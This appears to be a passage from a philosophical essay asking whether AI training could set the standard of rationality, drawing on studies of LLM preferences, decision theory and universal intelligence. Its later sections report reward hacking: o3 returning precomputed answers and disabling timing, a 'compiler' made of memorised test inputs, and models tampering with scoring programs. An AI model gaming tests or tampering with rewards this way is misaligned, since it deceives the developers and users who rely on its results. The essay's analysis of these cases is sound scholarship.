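An observer can recover a probability of 0.5 to within 0.075 from an agent that achieves goals of 101 steps at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. If an agent has only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but on goals of 10,001 steps, the observer can recover the same probability to within about 0.022. But if an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the first agent's estimate could be wrong by almost five times that chance, so the agent may know almost nothing about the danger.

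The theorem also excludes agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that always makes the best choice when its next action must achieve the goal, but its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

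The original proof covers only agents that see everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act at random, and to less general agents. Both results show that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults that model when planning. Other researchers use "world model" more loosely, and according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term can also refer to video generators and learned simulators.

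This theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities, whereas Savage's theorem can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. But this theorem takes the agent's goals as given, so an agent could satisfy all its conditions and still have circular preferences about which goal to pursue.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around a mean *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

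Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Circular preferences among three outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent that choosing at random would produce. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

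One of their results suggests a departure from standard rationality. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that larger models' answers came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which is also common in people. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in months. It prefers $100 now to $150 next month, because the delay halves the larger sum to $75. But it prefers $150 in 13 months to $100 in 12, so if it applies the same rule again a year from now, it will reverse its choice.

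### Changing the question

Preferences are of little use for predicting behaviour if they change with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with deliberate typing errors, different labels for the options and several phrasings, and the fitted utilities hardly changed. But models sometimes picked whichever option came first, or second, regardless of what it was. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference and average over both orders, which makes the utilities fit better. The better fit supports their interpretation, but some of the consistency appears only after averaging.

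Rewording a choice in a way that sways people is a harder test of a model's consistency than adding a typing error. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, varies the description of a medical programme that saves 100 people and checks whether the model's choice changes.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, forming a ladder of seven. They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100. They then had models choose between every version and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. Improving an outcome should never make a consistent model less likely to choose it over a given alternative.

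Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative is a separate test, so every model faced 3,000 of them. Across 16 model configurations, models passed only 59.5 per cent of these tests on average. The models did know which versions were better, since they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time when comparing two from the same ladder. A model might therefore prefer the fifth version to the fourth, yet choose the fourth over some other outcome more often than the fifth. The share of tests that models passed varied widely, and did not simply rise with size:

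| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |

All three sizes of GPT-5.4 did better when they reasoned before answering, but GLM-4.5 did worse. The test is strict in that a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, and most curves were close to rising steadily. However, a flat curve passes, so a model that chose every version over the alternative, or none of them, would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6's average curve was nearly flat, so part of its high score may reflect a lack of response to the improvements.

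Even preferences that are consistent across questions may have no influence on a model's behaviour in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. Some prompts said that a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked highly if the entry won, and others named an outcome it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

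The models were able to do better work, since the judges preferred what they produced 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for strong effort. The models also responded to what winning would bring about, because their work got worse when the promise was to fund something generally harmful. But their individual rankings didn't affect how well they worked. A person who gave consistent answers about which charities deserved money, but worked no harder for the best than for the worst, might be conscientious. The result is therefore compatible with some utility function that includes doing good work, but not with treating the fitted utilities as a general account of what drives the model.

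*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, an earlier forum post, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. It argues that training produces many habits of thought that helped in particular situations, and that neither animals nor trained networks have a single fixed utility function. One commenter replied that these habits can still become more consistent by ceasing to interfere with one another, without the whole agent becoming a utility maximiser. Others expected these systems to build successors that maximise utility, even if the systems themselves never maximise it.

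### Systematic and random errors

Inconsistency also matters when everyone agrees on the right answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. A heater set to 20 degrees that always warms the room to 22 has a bias of 2 and no variance. One that reaches 18 half the time and 22 the other half has no bias, but a variance of 4. Both have the same average squared error, because

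error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first heater, which resembles an AI that reliably pursues the wrong goal, and 1 for the second, which resembles an AI whose failures serve no goal.

They measured this share in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually by running each task at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions and repairs to real software. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error was random. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern. When a model answered the same question several times, its longer attempts were about as accurate as its shorter ones but had noticeably higher error-incoherence.

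Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

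A model can improve even as its error-incoherence, the random share of its error, rises. If training reduces bias² from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 8 to 3 while error-incoherence rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Developers can also reduce random errors by averaging several attempts. If bias² is 1 and variance is 3, averaging three independent attempts cuts variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 75 to 50 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

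They argue that failures of advanced AI may therefore look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks limit how widely this conclusion applies, because each had a clear target that the training reward probably matched. They expect systematic error to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, as in the example of the faulty test that requires a wrong answer. Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in decision theory, because an agent that cycled through circular preferences in exactly the same way every time would have no error-incoherence.

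### Learning from a predictor

Many reinforcement learners keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. These value-based learners need not satisfy the usual axioms of rationality, even in ordinary environments. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that one set of axioms for rational learners excludes common algorithms because they sometimes act at random to explore. In Newcomb-like environments, where rewards depend on predictions of the learner's policy, the estimates themselves can cause the learner to choose badly.

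Bell and colleagues analysed this case in 2021. According to the summary of their result in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), value-based learners can settle only on "ratifiable" policies and may miss the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if each of its acts is best, given the predictions that the policy itself leads to.

Suppose a learner facing Newcomb's problem takes one box with probability *q*, and the predictor, knowing *q* but not the learner's next choice, fills the opaque box with probability *q*. Taking one box then earns 1,000,000*q* dollars on average. Taking both earns $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so *q* falls towards zero as the learner gains experience. The learner ends up with $1,000 a round, although always taking one box would have earned $1,000,000 a round.

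If the predictor instead reliably foresees each individual act, one-boxing has the higher average payoff, so the same learner will take one box. This fits an early experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), in which simple learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma settled on the action with the highest expected utility.

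Some learners may never settle. One example is a learner that hides in a cave or a tree from a seeker who looks wherever it usually hides. If the learner nearly always picks the place with the better record, it will favour the cave until the seeker keeps finding it there, then switch to the tree, and continue switching back and forth forever. Choosing each place half the time is ratifiable, but the learner's rule prevents it from doing so for long.

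Natural selection would favour one-boxing even when the predictor knows only *q*, provided that each animal inherits its own *q* and faces predictions based on it. A mutant that always takes one box gets the million every time. The learner, by contrast, has a single policy and tries acts one at a time, so an occasional one-box choice leaves the prediction unchanged. Training and natural selection can therefore favour different choices in the same game.

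### Language models and copies of themselves

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment with a similar structure. The experimenters told the language model Kimi K2.6 that it was playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Kimi produced 16 answers to each prompt, and the experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

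If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average −0.07 points and the defectors 1.07. Training therefore always strengthens defection, even though each answer gets 1 point if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. The training reached universal defection in 70 steps.

Training also changed Kimi's stated opinions. Across 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct. On a set of 130 questions about such problems, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and two moved the other way. Its answers still depended heavily on the wording. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterwards. When asked whether the LessWrong forum recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes before or after training.

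The experimenters designed the game to produce this effect with few resources. They note that the push towards causal decision theory may be much weaker and noisier in more general training with several agents, and they have no good estimate of how strong it is when released models are trained. A commenter on the post who favours functional decision theory thought even that theory should probably recommend defecting in this set-up. The training compares answers only within a group, so when all 16 cooperate, none gains anything. On this view, Kimi may have learned a sensible response to its training and then applied it too broadly.

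Cooperation between models can also increase without such training. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity between language models can lead them to cooperate, much as reliable signals allowed cooperation in Topper's simulation. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions.

### How language models answer Newcomb's problem

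Those questions come from DTBench, a benchmark written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it has 407 questions with correct answers, on which guessing scores 40 per cent, and the 130 attitude questions used with Kimi. One question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Answering it requires working out when seeing less would help her, not just knowing the names of the theories.

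Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models that were more capable generally, and better at decision-theoretic reasoning in particular, were more likely to favour one-boxing. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* reported in 2025 that every model tested favoured one-boxing, though none mentioned functional or updateless decision theory. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026 and added the smoking problem, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. The models took one box but chose to smoke. Of causal, evidential and functional decision theory, only functional decision theory recommends both choices.

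Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each stated a preference for functional decision theory in all 100 attempts, according to the report on Kimi. This agreement is striking because philosophers remain divided on the question, but it only shows which theory the models endorse, not whether they act on it. Kimi's training shows that rewards can change both which theory a model endorses and how it behaves.

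### Training or imitation

Text that people have written probably influenced these answers a lot. Some of the models that took one box in 2025 called the predictor "Omega" and compared theories, using their initials. One commenter pointed out that LessWrong users discuss the problem this way, and that a randomly chosen philosopher would be less likely to. The link between capability and one-boxing has at least two possible explanations, since a more capable model may reason better or may remember more of what LessWrong users wrote. Comparing models trained with and without such discussions would help to distinguish these explanations.

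The utilities fitted to models' choices also seem to come more from training text than from reward. Larger models have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping pretraining text. Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least consistent on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, and most consistent on protecting life and species. They suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text. Reward is also unlikely to have depended on whether a model ranked a kayak above a horse.

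Later training probably makes such preferences more definite. A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining passed the ladder test 10 per cent of the time, while the fully trained version without reasoning passed 79.5 per cent of the time. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because Ajayi and colleagues used the pretrained version's probabilities instead of its written answers, and fine-grained probabilities are more likely to show tiny dips. The pretrained version's curves were closer to a steady rise than those of most other models.

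Reward more clearly affects what models know about consequences. A system rewarded for finishing long tasks has to learn what its actions do, whatever it has read, and the world-model theorem shows that no system can succeed across a wide range of tasks without that knowledge. Current models therefore come closest to standard rationality in knowing how to reach a goal and in answering direct questions about simple preferences. They are much further from having a single set of values that guides everything they do, and most training tasks do little to encourage one.

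## Whether training can set the standard of rationality

Ebtekar's last question in the 2025 post was whether the training that produces a superintelligence could serve as the selection. Training selects behaviour, so a defender of the selection-based definition could say that a system is rational if it behaves as training favours. "What training favours" could mean the behaviour that actually earned reward, the behaviour that developers meant to reward, or the behaviour that would earn the most reward under some idealised training.

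### Whatever earned the reward

If actual reward sets the standard, anyone with the training records can check what it favoured without taking sides in decision theory. But rewards often measure the wrong thing, and AI systems exploit this through reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

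Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem pass the tests 30 per cent of the time, and cheating attempts pass 90 per cent of the time. Training then favours cheating, so cheating is rational by this standard. If developers add a monitor that catches 60 per cent of cheats and gives them no reward, cheating is still rewarded 36 per cent of the time and remains rational. If the monitor catches 70 per cent, cheating is rewarded only 27 per cent of the time, and honesty becomes rational. Yet the problem, the user's needs and the system's own aims are the same in each case.

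A defender can accept this, because a system that cheats may be rational about reward, just as a careful burglar is instrumentally rational. DeepMind (2020) similarly observes that exploiting a loophole is a good sign for researchers who only want to know whether a learning algorithm can achieve the objective it is given. It is a problem for people who want the result the objective was supposed to represent.

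The comparison with the burglar works only if the system is pursuing reward. There is some evidence that o3 was pursuing something close to it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then tested what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

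However, METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so they must have learned to cheat earlier. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that such behaviour is a learned shortcut and not a sign of intelligence. A system that looks out of habit for answers that aren't there is more like the toad that swallows metal pellets than like a person who plans carefully to cheat.

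Honest systems are a bigger problem for the actual-reward standard. The US standards agency NIST describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which researchers built to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated on them in most cases. Suppose a system wants only to give its user a working program, sees that it cannot pass such a test honestly, and says so. If developers trained on these tests, it would earn nothing, while systems that cheated would earn full marks. The honest system would then be irrational by this standard, although its beliefs are accurate and it has done what it wanted to do. One could reply that it is irrational only *about reward*, but it has no reason to care about that.

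A powerful system might also take control of the standard. Anthropic uses the term "reward tampering" for when a model alters its own training process to increase its reward, and compares this to hacking an employer's payroll system. Suppose a system changes the scoring program so that every answer gets full marks. If training strengthens only answers that score above the group's average, it now strengthens none. The standard no longer applies to the system, much as selection no longer applied to the singleton after it destroyed its last rival, so nothing the system does afterwards can count as irrational.

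### What the developers intended

Developers' intentions seem to be a better standard, since nobody intends a coding system to fake its results. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far passing tests can diverge from doing what was intended on 30 programming tasks. They gave coding agents a description of the software and visible tests that each checked one feature. They then ran hidden tests that used the same features in combination, as real users would. Software that met the description would pass both sets.

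The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but in the worst case, on the largest projects, the software passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent's supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. If one program passes all the visible tests and 40 per cent of the hidden ones, while another passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 90 per cent of the hidden ones, a reward based on the visible tests would be higher for the first program, but the developers would want the second.

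But developers' intentions often include their own ideas about good reasoning. Suppose one company thinks it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and trains its system to do so, while another trains its system to take one. Both systems behave as intended, so both count as rational, although they make opposite choices in the same situation. The companies could instead agree to reward whichever choice is rational. But before training, they would have to identify that choice, which is what the definition was meant to let them do.

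Developers' intentions don't have to mention reasoning. A company may just want a compiler that works. But if such intentions set the standard, "rational" only means "does what its developers wanted", which is closer to obedience. Suppose a company intends a children's chess program to lose half its games, but the program acquires the aim of winning and wins every game. It has chosen its moves well even though it has failed its developers.

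Reward hacking has a similar ambiguity. According to METR figures that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of its attempts at one task, and in 95 per cent when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. These plans all went against the developers' intentions, but if o3 interpreted the request correctly but was not aiming to follow it, the fault lay in its aims and not in its reasoning.

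### Whether a designer makes a difference

Natural selection has no designer whose idea of rationality it could depend on. This may matter to a naturalist who wants to explain how reasoning arises from processes that do not reason. Defining a machine's rationality by its developers' intentions leaves open what makes the developers rational. If their rationality consists in being what natural selection favours, the explanation still depends on natural selection.

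But developers' intentions are natural facts too. They occur in brains that evolved, and they affect what machines do, just as a pigeon breeder's preferences affect which birds reproduce. So a naturalist has no reason to treat training as a less real form of selection. The objection to using intentions to set the standard of rationality is that doing so can be circular, and this would be true even if every intention had a complete physical explanation.

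Having no designer doesn't make selection a better standard of rationality either. Nobody designs the bugs in a scoring program, just as nobody designed the scarcity of sugar that gave people their taste for it. If being undesigned made a standard better, exploiting a bug would be a better example of rationality than solving the problem the developers intended.

### Training in every computable environment

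A standard of rationality based on idealised training might not depend on which rewards happened to be used or on the opinions of particular developers. The best-developed proposal of this kind is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researcher Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, Ebtekar's co-author. It defines intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and gives a mathematical measure of it. Although the measure is of intelligence, a defender of idealised training could say that an agent is rational to the extent that it scores well on it.

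In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1. The range of environments includes every one that a computer could simulate, even those with random events. If *V*<sub>μ</sub>(*π*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, the agent's universal intelligence is

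Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(*π*).

Here *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so success in one 10-bit environment counts as much as success in 1,024 20-bit environments. A computer that can only play chess scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among many.

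The agent with the highest score is called AIXI. It starts with these weights as its probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. But if idealised training rewarded agents across all these environments, it would favour those closest to AIXI. The definition would then match standard decision theory on learning and expected utility, with reward as the utility.

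Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the weights they give to environments reflect an idea of good reasoning. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" Players keep a note if they answer yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have noticed the pattern and will say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note, which the player has no way of knowing. A less intelligent player may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards the intelligent player on average, so they give more weight to simple environments, where Occam's razor (preferring the simplest explanation that fits) tends to succeed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with performance but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

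Their measure doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either. Each environment responds only to what the agent has done so far, so it cannot contain a predictor who reads the agent's disposition. We could replace the predictor with an environment that fills the opaque box after the agent chooses, but picking that substitute would again settle the problem in advance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the environment they reason about, which may allow a more faithful version of the problem.

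### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity requires a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, because a short translating program can make one machine imitate another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can still change how agents rank, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

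The choice of starting weights is fairly harmless for prediction, because a predictor with bad weights sees what happens next and corrects itself after a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that chooses actions may never try the one that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015) used this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that almost any policy can look excellent under some choice of weights.

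Their construction starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They add an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent does anything else. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight. Suppose it has 100 times the combined weight of the ordinary environments. If we rescale the weights to sum to one, an agent that does something at the start can expect a reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. Doing nothing might earn 0.05 on average, because some ordinary environments give reward whatever the agent does, and it would then be the better choice.

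Experience will not change the agent's belief in the punishing environment, because that environment looks exactly like the ordinary ones until the agent acts. As long as the agent does nothing, it gets no evidence against the belief. It will start acting only if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 from continuing to do nothing.

Leike and Hutter proved that for every policy a computer can follow, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores as close to the maximum as we like. AIXI built for one reference machine can also score almost zero on another, while other agents score almost 1 there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had made the similar point that we can choose a reference machine so that a single environment of our choice almost completely determines an agent's score.

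These machines need not be very exotic. In the example, the rigged machine can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with only seven extra bits. Adding environments to the list would not fix the problem, because the list already contains every computable environment. The weight given to each environment is still open, and changing the weights is enough to reverse the ranking.

### Attempts to remove the choice

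One response is to look for a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable set of weights for machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such set exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard one, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone still has to choose the standard machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine, and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that could compute it. This choice is less arbitrary, but it makes rationality depend on the physics of one universe, which using every computable environment was meant to avoid.

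Other standards, such as Pareto optimality, avoid weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Unfortunately, every policy passes this test, because for any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they behave differently.

A more demanding standard requires an agent's average performance to approach the best still possible in every computable environment. At least one known policy meets this standard whatever the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is a good one. An agent can meet it by walking into an inescapable trap, because even a simple policy may then be the best one available. An agent following the known policy also has to experiment in ways it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

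In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) blames the whole difficulty on treating software as separate from the hardware that interprets it. He describes agents as part of their environment and judges a rule by what it allows instead of by the length of its description. He argues that a learner should choose the least specific rule that fits its examples, and that this sets an objective upper limit on intelligence. But his argument holds only within a chosen "abstraction layer", a vocabulary for describing part of the world. It also treats all tasks as equally likely, because he thinks anything else would mean that the environment favours some goals over others, but treating them as equally likely is still a way of weighting them.

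Other researchers accept that many measures are possible. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) studies every measure that gives environments non-negative weights, including Legg and Hutter's. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proposes different ways to compare agents, partly because Legg and Hutter's measure weights simple environments so heavily. An agent's score depends almost completely on environments that programs of 100 bits or fewer can specify, although almost all environments need longer programs.

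Legg and Hutter returned to the problem with colleagues in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). They grant that the choice of machine may be more than a "theoretical nuisance", and suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a general predictor or agent on it. This could be a good way to build a capable system, since what it learned would reflect the world it has to act in. But as a definition of rationality, it again depends on actual training, in which people decide which sources are interesting.

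### After training

Even a perfect training objective would apply only to the system that training produced, and a superintelligence might change afterwards. Suppose that developers reward a coding system for finishing quickly, and that 40 per cent of its training tasks accidentally contain the answer. Looking for the answer takes one hour and solving the problem takes ten. A system that always looks first averages 7 hours per task instead of 10, so training favours looking. After release, only 1 per cent of tasks contain the answer, and the same habit raises the average from 10 hours to 10.9. If the system notices this and drops the habit, it departs from what training favoured but achieves its aim faster.

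A defender could reply that training also favoured the ability to reflect, so the change is still a product of training. But the same ability could lead the system to stop checking its work because it wrongly believed it never made mistakes. Training might explain both changes equally well. To call one an improvement and the other an error, we have to consider what the system wants and whether its beliefs are true.

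The problem grows if systems train their successors. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are already improving the next generation by creating better training data. Suppose one system mistakenly rewards its successor for ignoring rare disasters. If the training each system receives sets the standard, the successor is rational to ignore them, even if it wants to survive. If the original developers' training sets the standard for every later generation, a successor may be irrational for correcting one of the developers' mistakes.

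Similarly, evolution explains why people can reason, but they have since invented probability theory and used it to correct some evolved habits, such as judging someone more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. Training can also explain a machine's abilities, often in more detail, because developers can repeat it with a different reward and compare the results. But the explanation doesn't determine which answers are correct. A child may learn that seven eights are 56 because a teacher rewards that answer, but if the teacher had rewarded 54, the child would have learned a mistake.

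Like past selection, a training record can still be evidence of how to choose well, provided the reward measured something the system wants. That evidence weakens as the system's situation, aims and abilities come to differ from those in the record, and for a superintelligence that had rewritten itself many times, they might differ greatly.
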